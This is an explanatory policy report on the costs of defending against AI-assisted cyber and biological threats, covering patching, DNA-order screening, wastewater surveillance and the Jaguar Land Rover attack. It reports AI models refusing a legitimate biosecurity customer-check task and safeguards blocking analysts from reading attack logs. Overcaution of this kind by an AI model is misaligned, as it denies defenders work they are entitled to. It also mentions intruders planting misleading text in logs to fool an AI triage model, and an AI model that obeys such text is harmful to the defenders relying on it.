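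Combining many fixes in one update spreads the cost of testing, but users wait longer for each fix. A company that spends $4,000 testing each update pays $4,000 a month if it updates monthly and about $17,000 if it updates weekly. A fix that is ready on a random day waits about 15 days for a monthly update and three or four for a weekly one. By updating weekly, the company pays an additional $13,000 a month to shorten users' exposure to each flaw by an average of 11 or 12 days. Mozilla has moved Firefox's small updates from a monthly schedule to a roughly weekly one.

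Delays in patching have become more dangerous because models can use a published patch to locate the flaw and write an attack. Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring LLMs' impact on N-day exploits*, gave Mythos Preview 18 patches for the part of Firefox that runs code from websites. The model produced eight working exploits in about 12 hours, the first in under an hour. Mozilla had typically published these fixes in its source code 19 days before releasing them to users.

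The model also produced eight full exploits from 21 patches for the Windows kernel, although it had no source code. This cost $15,700 in total, or about $2,000 per exploit. Xiao and colleagues note that Microsoft's automatic patching service usually takes seven days to offer an update to 90 per cent of a company's devices, and forces a restart only on day 11. Earlier attackers were slower. The WannaCry attack of 2017 came 59 days after the patch, and a 2020 analysis found that attackers took a month or more to exploit 16 of 25 flaws.

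The tests covered only one step of an attack, and Xiao and colleagues used a standalone version of Firefox's engine instead of the whole browser. But attackers no longer need a restricted model for this step. Epoch AI reported in October that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 had turned unreleased Firefox fixes into working exploits for about $1,000 each. Lambert (2026) notes in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* that an attacker would still have to get Firefox users to visit a malicious website.

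Some real attacks now begin within a day of a flaw's disclosure. According to Digital Today, which cites Google's M-Trends 2026 report, attackers used a flaw in the AI development tool Langflow 20 hours after it was disclosed, and one in another tool, Marimo, after less than 10 hours. Neither time is typical.

McAfee (2026), in *Cyber expert's ominous 'world is ending' answer on outages spooks Washington*, quotes the former New York Times reporter Nicole Perlroth, who said that the mean time to exploit a flaw had fallen to minus seven days, a figure that circulated widely in November. A negative time presumably means that attackers used the flaw before a patch was available. But a few very early attacks can pull down a mean. If attackers used nine flaws 10 days after they were patched and a tenth flaw 160 days before it was patched, the mean would be minus seven days, although quick patching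 would have stopped nine of the ten attacks.

Patching also leaves attackers with other ways in. Hive Security reports that attackers exploited software flaws in 31 per cent of the breaches in Verizon's 2026 report, making this the most common way in. Faster patching alone would probably not have prevented the rest.

### When patches cause outages

Installing patches faster leaves less time to test them. Former security officials warn that the pressure to fix flaws quickly can increase the risk of downtime (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Recent tech outages raise concerns over how agencies, businesses maintain critical systems*).

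Several large American organisations had outages between 11 and 17 November 2026. The companies and the government said there was no evidence of a cyberattack or of any link between the outages. Some of their explanations, reported by Grantham-Philips and colleagues, support the idea that patching was to blame more than others do.

| Outage | Public explanation | Did an official or the company blame security patching? |
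|---|---|---|
| Microsoft 365 | A failure during a server upgrade, and a hidden defect in a network fix from the summer | No; Microsoft didn't state the purpose of the fix |
| Federal Aviation Administration | A malfunction in its network | No |
| JPMorgan Chase | A software bug affecting internal hardware systems | Not publicly |
| Apple | An internal update | No |
| National Security Agency (NSA) | Scheduled routine maintenance | Yes, the director of national intelligence |

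The director, Jay Clayton, told Fox News that some systems, including some at the NSA, had failed to restart after organisations patched flaws in PHP, a programming language used by websites around the world. AI had helped to find those flaws in October. The NSA outage is the only one in the table that a named official has publicly attributed to security patching.

*Banks and the NSA blame US outages on rushed fixes* (Stanciuc, 2026) describes a Washington Sun report in which three anonymous sources said that Wall Street executives and the NSA had privately blamed the outages on a rush to fix flaws found by AI. The claim is plausible but second-hand, and JPMorgan's public explanation neither confirms nor contradicts it. This evidence is too weak to count the Federal Aviation Administration's outage, which grounded flights nationwide for over four hours, as a cost of patching.

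Outages could become more common even if testing stayed as careful as it is now. Stanciuc reports that Microsoft's monthly update fixed about 1,400 flaws in October, compared with about 170 a year earlier. If each fix had the same small chance of breaking something, eight times as many fixes would cause about eight times as many failures. AI may not explain the whole increase. Epoch AI, which tracks serious flaws published by 21 major organisations, thinks easier discovery almost certainly explains some of the recent rise, but perhaps not all of it.

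A sensible decision can also lead to more outages. Suppose an outage would cost a company $1 million, and testing a patch for longer makes an outage less likely but leaves the company open to attack. In the table below, each day of delay adds either $1,000 or $4,000 to the expected loss from attacks.

| Days of testing | Chance of an outage | Expected outage loss | Total loss at $1,000 a day | Total loss at $4,000 a day |
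|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | $20,000 | $20,000 | $20,000 |
| 1 | 1% | $10,000 | $11,000 | $14,000 |
| 3 | 0.5% | $5,000 | $8,000 | $17,000 |
| 7 | 0.25% | $2,500 | $9,500 | $30,500 |

When attacks are slow, the company should test a patch for three days. If AI makes each day of delay four times as dangerous, the company should test for only one day, even though this doubles the chance of an outage. Its total loss rises from $8,000 to $14,000. More than half of the increase comes from outages rather than attacks, so counting only break-ins would understate the harm from AI-assisted hacking.

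The best delay also depends on the system. An outage on a hospital's patient-record system may cost much more than one on its public website, so the hospital should probably test patches for the record system longer. In the meantime, it can reduce the danger by limiting which machines can connect to that system.

### Basic security and the shape of the curve

Many defences don't depend on any particular patch. Anthropic recommends established controls from bodies such as the UK's National Cyber Security Centre. These controls include safer default settings, detailed logs, and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. One such measure can protect against many flaws, including those nobody has found yet.

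These measures probably have a low marginal cost compared with other defences. If they would stop most attacks, an organisation that hasn't taken them should usually do so before paying for AI to search its code for flaws.

However, measures that stop most attacks may not prevent most of the damage. Suppose that 95 of 100 attacks would each cause $10,000 of damage and the other five would each cause $1 million. Basic measures that stopped only the 95 smaller attacks would prevent just 16 per cent of the damage. Attackers would also adapt. They can rely on old methods while many targets are badly protected, but would have more reason to develop better ones if most organisations improved their defences.

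Basic security practice isn't always cheap. It normally includes installing patches promptly, which brings the costs of testing and downtime. An analyst who lists "basic security" and "patching" as separate measures may therefore count the same protection twice. If many organisations still haven't followed this long-standing advice, they may face costs that outsiders overlook. For example, a small council might have to replace a 15-year-old payroll system before it could require a second login step.

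Preventing flaws is one of the more expensive options. Xiao and colleagues suggest rewriting critical software in languages such as Rust that rule out most memory errors, or adding protections that block whole classes of attack. Either approach would leave fewer new flaws to patch. Suppose a rewrite costs $2 million and each patch costs $5,000. Through savings on patches alone, the rewrite would pay for itself in under seven months if it prevented 60 flaws a month, but would take 33 years if it prevented only one a month.

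## What does it cost to screen DNA orders?

Software makers can patch a program within days, but developing a vaccine against a new disease takes much longer, so biological defence depends more on controlling the materials an attacker needs. One of these is made-to-order DNA. A customer sends a genetic sequence to a company, called a provider, which makes the DNA and ships it. Laboratories use it to develop vaccines, diagnostic tests and crops. In 2002, researchers also used it to make poliovirus. According to *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), this showed that the technology could be used for harm as well as good, and companies began looking for ways to prevent misuse.

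An AI model can give someone advice or a design, but that person still has to obtain physical material, and a provider can refuse to supply it. *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, a strategy from the think tank Institute for Progress (IFP), points out that an order shows both what the customer wants and who the customer is. Screening works whichever AI model or tool the customer used, including open-weight models and specialised tools without safeguards. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3 per cent of biological design tools had safety measures in 2025. Screening also doesn't limit what biologists can ask an AI model, whereas a classifier may block their questions.

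### Computing is cheap and staff are not

A provider's software first compares each order with a list of sequences of concern, which are stretches of DNA linked to dangerous pathogens or toxins. If the software flags a match, an expert decides whether the sequence is dangerous. Staff then check whether the customer has a good reason to want it by looking up the customer's employer and past research, and perhaps asking for documents such as a biosafety approval. *Next Steps for Access to Safe, Secure DNA Synthesis* explains that members of the International Gene Synthesis Consortium (IGSC), the main industry group, supply genes from regulated pathogens only to laboratories doing legitimate research. Screening also requires the provider to keep records and the customer to wait.

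The best cost figures come from a 2025 study for the UK by the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank. *Evaluating AI-assisted customer verification for synthetic nucleic acid screening* (Acelas, Palya and colleagues, 2026) quotes its results for gene-length orders, those longer than 200 bases (the units of DNA). Averaged over all orders, checking the sequence costs £0.10 and checking the customer costs £0.95. For a flagged order, the sequence check costs £0.53 and the customer check costs £73. These figures are consistent with each other if the software flags about 1.3 per cent of orders and only those need a full customer check.

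Estimates of the flag rate vary widely. *Practical Questions for Securing Nucleic Acid Synthesis* puts it at about 5 per cent. *A system capable of verifiably and privately screening global DNA synthesis* reports that SecureDNA, an automated system, flagged 0.85 per cent of more than 150,000 sequences made by providers in the United States, Europe and China. Based on what compliance staff at screening companies expected, RAND Europe's *Cost–benefit analysis for synthetic nucleic acid screening in the European Union* (2026) predicts that if the law required screening, providers would flag between 0.5 and 4 per cent of orders and release 95 to 99 per cent of those after review.

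The table below applies the UK costs to 10,000 gene-length orders, assuming that each flagged order costs £73 to review, whatever the flag rate.

| Flag rate | Sequence checks | Customer checks | Cost per order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.85% (SecureDNA) | £1,000 | £6,205 | £0.72 |
| 1.3% (implied by the UK figures) | £1,000 | £9,490 | £1.05 |
| 4% (top of RAND Europe's range) | £1,000 | £29,200 | £3.02 |
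| 5% (*Practical Questions*) | £1,000 | £36,500 | £3.75 |

Free software would save the provider at most £1,000 in any of these cases, while halving false positives would save £3,000 to £18,000. At a flag rate of 1.3 per cent, the provider would review 130 orders and refuse between one and seven, so each refusal would cost roughly £1,600 to £8,100. Most of the refused customers would probably also be legitimate.

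The cost of reviewing a flagged order is as uncertain as the flag rate. In a test by Acelas and colleagues, people took 15.6 minutes on average to check a customer, which cost $14.04 at $54 an hour. *Practical Questions* says that reviewing one flag can take several hours, and three hours at the same wage would cost $162. Part of the gap exists because the test ended with a first decision and left out any later correspondence with the customer. RAND Europe assumed €100 per flagged order but noted that some companies cite $20. In its model, spending 10 per cent more time on each customer check raises the total cost of mandatory screening by about 9 per cent.

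AI could reduce this cost considerably. Acelas and colleagues got it down to $1.18 per customer by having the best model gather the information and a person review it. The model was right 90.2 per cent of the time, compared with 89.0 per cent for two of the paper's co-authors, who were not trained screeners. The test had only 41 customer profiles. The models were also easier to deceive than one would expect from these scores. In a separate test with a fabricated customer, eight of the ten AI set-ups mistook an invented company for a real one.

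Acelas and colleagues had to leave out several models, including OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet, because these models often refused the task on biosecurity grounds. Safeguards against biological misuse therefore made a biological defence harder to run, which is a cross-effect. If every capable model refused, checking a customer would cost about $13 more. Other models did the task, so the actual added cost is presumably small.

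### Research that doesn't happen

RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening would cost the EU an average of €660 million a year over ten years. Screening by providers accounts for €270 million of this and lost research for €310 million. Research organisations would spend another €69 million on paperwork and changes to how they buy DNA, and governments would spend less than €20 million. The providers' share includes indirect costs, such as legal advice and monitoring, as well as the direct cost of reviewing orders. RAND Europe expects a legal duty to screen to bring indirect costs of one to three times the direct ones, so a review that costs €100 directly would cost between €200 and €400 in total.

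Most of the research lost to screening would never appear in providers' records, because researchers would not place the orders. RAND Europe expects providers to wrongly refuse one to 11 of every 10,000 orders, and researchers to forgo another 60 per 10,000 because DNA costs more, they want to avoid the trouble or they have moved their work abroad. It values each lost order at €1,000, with a range from €100 to €3,100. These numbers are weak, since they rest partly on interviews with just three providers and one user of synthetic DNA.

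Delays are another cost to customers. If each of the 130 flagged orders in the earlier example arrived two days late, and each day cost the laboratory £50, the total would be £13,000, more than the provider spends on screening all 10,000 orders. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure. Many laboratories can do other work while they wait, but a team testing samples during an outbreak may not be able to.

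### Where the next step costs more

Regulators can make screening stricter by requiring it for shorter sequences. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security explains that the American framework of 2024 started with stretches of 200 bases, and the policy that replaced it in November 2026 covers orders of 50 or more. Screening adds a larger percentage to the price of short strands because they are cheaper. A £1.05 check adds about 1 per cent to the price of a £100 gene but about 10 per cent to that of a £10 strand. RAND Europe did not consider screening strands of 30 bases or fewer, which laboratories mostly use for routine tests, because doing so would affect so many customers and providers.

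Adding categories of concern also produces more flags. About half of SecureDNA's flags, 0.455 per cent of all sequences, came from unregulated viruses that can infect people, which several providers had asked to be alerted about. At £73 a review, this category adds £0.33 to the average order, compared with £0.29 for everything else on the list. If the unregulated viruses are less dangerous, as most of them probably are, including them raises the provider's cost per unit of harm averted.

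Better lists lower the cost of screening by reducing false alarms. SecureDNA exempted another 0.45 per cent of sequences that matched a regulated organism or a human virus only because they contained DNA that biologists commonly use. Without that exemption, it would have flagged about half as many sequences again. *Practical Questions* likewise recommends removing harmless genes from the databases that screening tools use.

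Small providers pay more per order because some costs don't depend on volume. If a compliance system costs £50,000 a year, it adds £0.50 to each order at a company that fills 100,000 orders a year and £50 at one that fills 1,000. *Screening State of Play*, based on interviews with providers, reports that building a database can be expensive for new or small companies. The providers disagreed about whether it was cheaper to screen in-house or hire a contractor. A contractor that charges per order would remove much of the small company's disadvantage.

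Benchtop machines, which print DNA in the customer's own laboratory, need a different kind of control because the customer doesn't order each sequence. The new American policy requires machines to run only jobs that an approved screening service has authorised. But it applies only to new machines, according to *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定* (王, 2026), a Chinese report. Manufacturers may offer to buy back or exchange old ones but don't have to. Covering the machines already in use would therefore cost far more per machine than building the control into new ones.

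Screening software also needs updating as AI advances. In October 2025, Wittmann and co-authors reported in *Science* that the tools then in use did not reliably recognise harmful proteins that AI had redesigned. They developed updates that greatly improved detection of the versions most likely to work, although the tools still missed some. A developer pays for an update once and can supply it to every provider, so it costs little per order. But an update can be expensive if it flags more harmless orders. If it raised the flag rate from 1.3 to 1.5 per cent, the additional reviews would cost about £0.15 per order, more than the sequence check itself.

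### Who has to screen

In the United States, the duty to screen depends on who pays for the research. *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?*, from the non-profit Nuclear Threat Initiative, explains the policy that the White House issued on 5 November 2026. Anyone who receives federal funding for life sciences will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, from certified suppliers. The suppliers must screen orders with a service verified by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), check their customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027. A laboratory that breaks the rules can lose its funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

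The policy doesn't cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. A supplier with both kinds of customer may decide to screen everyone, but one that sells only to private buyers has little reason to. Congress could close this gap. *Why Universal Gene Synthesis Screening Protects American Biotech*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes a Senate bill that would require every provider that sells to American customers to screen orders. A House bill, H.R. 10197, was introduced on 31 August and sent to committee, according to PolicySoup's *H.R. 10197 (119th)* (2026).

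The European Commission proposed mandatory screening in December 2025 as part of the EU Biotech Act, which was still a draft when Acelas and colleagues published their study in July 2026. The UK has had voluntary guidance since October 2024. In February 2026, in a written answer to a question about the UK cost study, the minister Patrick Vallance told Parliament that the government was monitoring how many organisations followed the guidance.

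### The gaps in voluntary screening

Voluntary screening covers much of the market, but nobody knows how much. The IGSC has long said that its members account for about 80 per cent of gene synthesis, a figure that dates from 2009 and RAND Europe calls unverified. Five large companies, all IGSC members, earn 45 to 50 per cent of global revenue. An international map of 1,000 providers lists 69 that are known to screen and 16 that don't, and has little information about the rest.

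Screening most orders would still give limited protection against deliberate misuse, because someone with harmful aims can look for a provider that doesn't screen. If providers with 80 per cent of orders screened them well, they would catch roughly 80 per cent of the dangerous orders that customers placed by mistake, but the remaining 20 per cent of the market would matter disproportionately for deliberate misuse. RAND Europe's model accounts for this. The last column of the table below divides each policy's additional cost by the additional share of attacks it stops.

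| EU policy | Average cost per year | Attacks stopped | Cost per additional percentage point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voluntary guidance | €38 million | 1% | €38 million |
| Condition of EU research funding | €140 million | 6% | €20 million |
| Legal requirement for all | €660 million | 35% | €18 million |

As screening covers more providers, the cost per attack stopped therefore falls instead of rising as usual, because providers that don't screen become harder to find. Stricter screening at a provider that already screens does raise the cost per attack stopped. The figure for voluntary guidance is very uncertain because the estimated share of attacks it stops ranges from zero to 3 per cent. The table leaves out the accidents that the policies also prevent. Even the legal requirement would fail to stop 65 per cent of attacks, mostly because attackers could still order from suppliers outside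 the EU.

RAND Europe estimates that mandatory screening would have an average net benefit of €3.5 billion a year over ten years. The €4.6 billion a year in its summary is the estimate for 2036 alone. Nearly all of the benefit comes from a small reduction in the chance of a pandemic. The model starts from a yearly chance of about 1 per cent that people cause a pandemic on the scale of COVID-19, and the costs of screening would exceed its benefits if the true chance were below 0.06 per cent. Sentinel Bio, a funder that campaigns for DNA screening, commissioned the study.

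### Who should pay?

A provider that screens DNA orders pays the full cost of a benefit that everyone shares. *Safety by design* points out that DNA has become cheaper to make but not to screen, so companies that screen voluntarily are at a growing disadvantage. It lists several remedies, including paying companies to screen, sending follow-up work to specialist firms and legally requiring all providers to screen.

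Supporters of a legal screening requirement want the industry and its customers to pay for it. AEI's *Competitive Compliance* (2026) argues that uniform rules would stop careful companies from losing business to careless ones. Most customers could easily afford screening. RAND Europe estimates that a mandate would add about 20 per cent to the price of DNA orders, but DNA usually makes up less than 1 per cent of a research budget, so the total cost of research would usually rise by no more than about 0.2 per cent.

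Large American providers have endorsed a law that would require the whole market to screen orders. They may be right, but many of them already screen, so the law would mainly raise their competitors' costs. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins 2026) lists regulatory capture, in which an industry shapes rules for its own benefit, as a risk. AEI finds this worry largely unpersuasive because the market is fragmented and screening tools are cheap or free. But even with free tools, providers have to pay staff to review flagged orders, which is where most of the money goes.

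There is a good case for using public money to help small providers, because the public gets most of the benefit. But if a government paid £73 for each flagged order, it would remove the provider's reason to reduce false positives. If it instead paid £1 for each order screened, a provider could keep what it saved by flagging fewer harmless orders. The government would still have to test providers to make sure they weren't also missing dangerous ones.

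So far, the American government has not provided enough money for the work it has assigned. 王 reports that Drew Endy of Stanford University doubts NIST will get the funds to do so much in so little time, and that Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expects a lot of extra work for universities' biosafety officers. Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University considers screening necessary but also wants more spending on vaccine research and hospital preparedness, which would help in a natural pandemic too.

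## What do detection and recovery cost?

Some attackers will get past DNA screening and patched software, so defenders also pay to detect attacks early and repair the damage. The cost of detection depends mainly on how early defenders need the warning. Recovery costs are harder to estimate because a few very large incidents make up much of the total, and money cannot undo some kinds of harm.

### Sequencing sewage and swabs

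Most disease tests look for known pathogens, so an engineered virus could spread widely before anyone noticed. Metagenomic sequencing reads fragments of genetic material in a sample, whatever organism they came from, and software looks for suspicious ones. The Nucleic Acid Observatory (NAO), part of the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, uses this method on wastewater and nasal swabs. Kaufman, who co-leads the NAO, is particularly concerned about a "stealth" pandemic, in which people pass on a virus long before they have noticeable symptoms.

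One wastewater sample can cover a whole city, but very little of the genetic material in it comes from viruses that infect people. Kaufman estimates that if 1 per cent of people caught covid in the past week, about one in ten million genetic fragments in the sample would come from the virus. To find 100 viral fragments, a laboratory would have to read about a billion fragments, which costs roughly $900 at list prices. Flu is 10 to 100 times rarer in wastewater, so finding 100 flu fragments would cost between $9,000 and $90,000 per sample.

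Swabs contain much more of a respiratory virus. In a combined sample from 200 people, with the same infection rate, about one fragment in 5,000 would come from covid, so reading 500,000 fragments would be enough. But the NAO collects only about 30 swabs an hour, so collecting 200 takes nearly seven hours. Smaller pools are cheaper but may include nobody who is infected, as *Investigating the Sensitivity of Pooled Swab Sampling for Pathogen Early Detection* (Grimm and Bradshaw, 2024) discusses. If 1 per cent of people are infected, the chance that a pool includes no infected people is 13 per cent for a pool of 200 and 74 per cent for a pool of 30.

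In *Simulating Approaches to Metagenomic Pandemic Identification*, Kaufman and Rice (2024) compared swab and wastewater sampling at about $1 million a year each. They found swabs about twice as sensitive for a virus that sheds like covid, but warned that they knew many of the inputs only to within a factor of ten. Kaufman later said that swabs, which the Nucleic Acid Observatory was then collecting in batches of 25 to 30, could not yet compete with wastewater on cost.

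### What does an earlier warning cost?

Rice (2024), in *NAO Cost Estimate*, modelled how much sequencing one site needs. Leaving out a small correction for the gap between samples, the formula is:

n = (r + β) × K/(b × c) × e^(rt)

Here n is the number of fragments the laboratory must read per day, K is the number of viral fragments that triggers an alarm, and c is the share of people infected by the time of the alarm. The factor b converts the share of people currently infected into the virus's share of the fragments. The epidemic grows at rate r, people recover at rate β, and t is the delay between taking a sample and analysing the data.

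Halving c, the share of people who have been infected by the time the system raises the alarm, doubles the sequencing needed. If infections double every week, this brings the alarm forward by only a week, so each extra week of warning costs twice as much as the one before. Suppose a system raises the alarm when 1 per cent of people have been infected, and costs $1 million a year, nearly all of it for sequencing. Raising the alarm one week earlier would add $1 million a year, a second week would add another $2 million, and a third another $4 million.

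Shortening the time from sample to result can be cheaper than deeper sequencing as a way to detect outbreaks earlier. In 2026 SecureBio received $17.2 million from the OpenAI Foundation, partly to cut that time from 14 days to three. If infections double weekly, gaining those 11 days through deeper sequencing would mean tripling the amount of sequencing. Kaufman estimates that a system able to detect a new pathogen before one person in 1,000 is infected would cost around $10 million a year, so tripling its sequencing could add up to $20 million a year. SecureBio has not yet shown that it can reach three days, and reported that its fastest result by March 2026 took seven.

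Sampling more often saves little sequencing. If infections double every week, a site that samples weekly needs about 4 per cent more sequencing than one that samples continuously.

The cost also varies greatly between places and laboratories. *Inferring the sensitivity of wastewater metagenomic sequencing for early detection of viruses* (Grimm, Kaufman and colleagues) used data from three American wastewater studies to estimate the yearly cost of one site. The table lists the estimate from each study, from lowest to highest. In each estimate, an alarm required 100 viral fragments.

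| Virus and method | Share infected at detection | Lowest | Middle | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Like norovirus | 1% | $52,200 | $86,800 | $141,000 |
| Like norovirus | 0.01% | $141,000 | $144,000 | $5.91 million |
| Like covid | 1% | $144,000 | $271,000 | $11.8 million |
| Like covid | 0.01% | $1.98 million | $7.87 million | Over $1 billion |
| Like covid, with probes | 1% | $69,100 | $101,000 | No estimate |
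| Like covid, with probes | 0.01% | $69,100 | $287,000 | No estimate |

For a virus like covid at 1 per cent, the highest estimate is about 80 times the lowest. Grimm and colleagues suspect that differences in sewers and laboratory methods cause the gap. If laboratory methods explain much of it, copying the best method could save more than a large fall in sequencing prices would.

Detecting an outbreak at 0.01 per cent instead of 1 per cent takes 100 times as much sequencing. But the lower two cost estimates for covid rise only 14-fold and 29-fold, because each sample has a fixed processing cost and bigger sequencing machines cost less per fragment.

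Probes, which pick out the genetic material of chosen viruses, cut the cost of the earlier covid warning by more than 95 per cent, but they may miss a virus they weren't designed to detect. They also cost more per sample than the most targeted tests. *Developing and benchmarking one health genomic surveillance tools for influenza A virus* reports reagent costs of $533 to $572 per sample for probes and $173 for methods that copy selected stretches of the flu genome.

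These estimates are for a system that, on average, detects the virus by the target date. Rice expects a site to need 1.5 to 3 times as much sequencing to be 95 per cent sure of doing so. Viruses that people shed less of also cost more to detect. In 2025, the NAO estimated that detecting a virus like flu before about 2 per cent of people had caught it would take three runs a week on a large sequencing machine. At Kaufman's list price, that costs about $2.5 million a year, so detecting it before one in 1,000 people had caught it would cost around $50 million. Kaufman's $10 million is presumably for a virus that is easier to detect.

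Sequencing is getting cheaper, though. By April 2025 it cost an eighth of what the NAO had estimated two years earlier. If infections double every week, that drop gives three more weeks of warning for the same money.

### Covering more places

Deeper sequencing at one site can't replace monitoring more sites, because an outbreak could start in a city that nobody monitors. Suppose a laboratory can detect a virus in one city of a million people when 0.1 per cent of them, or 1,000 people, are infected. If it splits the same amount of sequencing across ten such cities, it can detect outbreaks in any of them, but an outbreak confined to one city must reach 10,000 infections first.

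*Deep untargeted wastewater metagenomic sequencing from sewersheds across the United States* (Justen, Rushford and colleagues, 2026) describes a network of 27 sites that serve 13 million people. The network sequences about a billion pairs of fragments per sample. At $900 a sample, sequencing weekly samples from one more site would cost about $47,000 a year, plus staff and transport.

Those other costs can be large. SecureBio plans to raise its sequencing to 80 billion pairs a week. At list prices, this would cost about $3.7 million a year, less than a quarter of its new grant. New sites also have start-up costs. *Budget impact of wastewater surveillance for COVID-19 in a large urban jail* reports that planning and mapping the sewers cost $25,186, almost all of it for labour, and that a round of tests at eight points cost $4,285. Including start-up, the first round cost $29,471, and each further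 round should cost about a seventh of that.

The IFP has proposed a national American detection system costing up to $100 million a year. It would spend $44 million on swabs at 20 airports, to detect a respiratory virus before 0.015 per cent of air travellers had caught it. It would spend another $10 million on testing aircraft wastewater at six airports, to detect the virus before 0.04 per cent of travellers had caught it. These figures come partly from simulations, and travellers are not a random sample of the population.

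Most of these estimates come from people who build such systems and seek funding for them. RAND's *Strategies to Improve Detection of Novel Pandemic Pathogens* (Demarsh, Nascimento de Lima and colleagues, 2026) provides a separate check. It models a deployed military population and compares environmental sampling with two other systems, one based on patients' symptoms and one on wearable sensors. Environmental sampling improved detection most in the main scenario, but its advantage shrank for diseases that spread quickly or nearly always cause symptoms. Demarsh and colleagues recommend a limited trial to find out the real costs.

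Nascimento de Lima, Karr and colleagues estimated in *The value of environmental surveillance for pandemic response* that five days' extra warning of a pandemic like covid could reduce first-year deaths from 149 to 134 per 100,000 people. They estimated the net benefit at $1,450 per person, with a range from $609 to $2,740. If such a pandemic has a 1 per cent chance of starting each year, the extra warning is worth about $14.50 per person per year. IFP's system would cost about 30 cents per American, so even a much less effective system could pay for itself, but only if governments act on its warnings.

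### Detecting intruders in a network

Software that monitors a computer network produces alerts, and staff have to check which are real. Suppose a company pays $100,000 a year for the software, which produces 500 alerts a day. If each alert takes ten minutes to check and staff cost $60 an hour, checking costs about $1.8 million a year. If nearly all the alerts are false, halving the number of false alarms would save about $900,000 a year, nine times the price of the software.

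Staff also have to be on duty when an attack happens. Someone who works 40 hours covers less than a quarter of the week, and AI agents broke into Hugging Face over a weekend. Keeping one person on duty at all times takes more than four full-time employees, or five or six allowing for holidays and illness. At $120,000 each, five would cost $600,000 a year, even if they had only a few alerts to check each night. A small organisation can usually share this cost by hiring a service that monitors many customers' networks.

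AI could make checking much cheaper. Suppose a model reads 20,000 tokens about each alert and writes 1,000 in reply. At the November 2026 prices of Mythos Preview's successor, each check would cost 20 cents, compared with $10 for a person. If the model passed a tenth of the alerts to staff, the company would spend about $220,000 a year on checking instead of $1.8 million. But the model might dismiss a real attack, perhaps because the intruder had planted misleading text in the logs.

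If a developer's safeguards stopped the model from reading attack logs, as happened to Hugging Face's staff, the company could lose at most this saving. The cross-effect would be about $1.6 million a year, or less if another model could do the job nearly as well.

False alarms cost far more when staff respond by switching systems off, so the cost of detection depends partly on how expensive a shutdown is. A company can avoid needless shutdowns by waiting until it is certain there is an intruder, but waiting gives the intruder more time.

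### What the Jaguar Land Rover attack cost

When the British carmaker Jaguar Land Rover suffered a cyberattack in late August 2025, it shut down all its systems worldwide. Its main British factories stopped for about five weeks. The Cyber Monitoring Centre, an independent non-profit, estimated that the attack cost the British economy £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, according to Retail Systems' *Jaguar Land Rover outage estimated as 'most damaging cyber event'*. Tom's Hardware notes that the estimate comes from modelling scenarios.

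| Kind of cost | Available figure | Is it a real loss? |
|---|---|---|
| Direct response | £196 million in JLR's accounts for July to September | Mostly |
| Lost output at JLR | £108 million a week, modelled | Yes, apart from sales that JLR made later |
| Losses to suppliers, dealers and local firms | Less than half of the £1.9 billion | Yes, after subtracting costs they avoided |
| Government-backed loan | £1.5 billion | No, unless the lending itself has costs |
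| Early payments to suppliers | Up to £500 million | No, mostly a change in timing |

ITPro reports that the £108 million a week covers fixed costs and lost profit on nearly 5,000 vehicles, or roughly £22,000 each. Five weeks would come to £540 million, and adding the £196 million of cyber-related costs in JLR's accounts brings the total to £736 million. But Automotive Manufacturing Solutions' *JLR & Production Resilience* reports that JLR bears more than half of the £1.9 billion, or over £950 million, which leaves a gap of more than £210 million. Slow production after the restart probably explains much of the gap, since output returned to normal only in mid-November.

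JLR's accounts don't establish the total. JLR (2025) reported a loss of £485 million for July to September, before exceptional items such as the £196 million, compared with a profit of £398 million a year earlier. For the next quarter, JLR (2026) reported a loss of £310 million, compared with a profit of £523 million a year earlier. Profits fell by £1.7 billion across the two quarters, but American tariffs and the planned end of older Jaguar models contributed to the fall.

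Some of JLR's lost sales were not lost to society, because some customers waited and bought their cars later, while others bought from another company, such as BMW. When a sale moved to a German factory, Britain lost much more than the world as a whole did. Suppliers also lose less than their missing revenue. For example, a parts maker that loses £1 million in sales but saves £600,000 on materials is £400,000 worse off.

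The loan and the early payments helped companies survive the stoppage, but adding them to the £1.9 billion would count much of the damage twice. JLR has to repay the loan, and if it defaulted, taxpayers would bear a loss that would otherwise have fallen on the lenders. Similarly, a £10 million insurance payout moves that much of the loss from the victim to the insurer.

Ransoms are also transfers, but they need a separate line in the estimate because few analysts would count the criminals' gain as a benefit to society, and the money may finance more attacks.

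### Paying to recover faster

Companies pay some recovery costs before an attack, when they keep backups, test whether they can restore them, and rehearse working without their usual systems. In the formula for the best mix, this preparation belongs in D, the cost of defence. Emergency repairs and lost output belong in H, the remaining harm, because they arise only if an attack succeeds. A restriction that prevents the attack avoids the repairs and lost output, but it doesn't recover the money already spent on preparation.

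Suppose a carmaker has a 2 per cent chance each year of an attack that stops production for five weeks, costing £108 million a week. Its expected loss is £10.8 million a year. If spending £3 million a year on preparation would shorten the stoppage to two weeks, the expected loss would fall to £4.3 million. D rises by £3 million and H falls by £6.5 million, so the preparation is worthwhile. Shortening the stoppage by another week would save only £2.2 million a year, and might cost more than that.

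The result depends on the backups working. If the company never tests the backups and they have a 50% chance of failing, they save only about £3.2 million a year, barely more than they cost. Making sure they work would be worth up to another £3.2 million a year.

Companies may still prepare too little. If JLR bears just over half of the loss from such an attack, its incentive to prepare reflects only about half the benefit of a faster recovery. The prospect of government-backed loans may weaken that incentive further, although refusing to help could have bankrupted suppliers who had no say in JLR's security.

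### Why typical costs can mislead

Earlier attacks on the retailers Marks & Spencer and Co-op cost a combined £270 million to £440 million, according to Automotive Manufacturing Solutions. JLR therefore accounts for 81 to 88 per cent of the three companies' combined costs. The Bank of England cited the JLR attack as one reason Britain's economy grew slightly less than expected in the third quarter of 2025, ComplexDiscovery reports.

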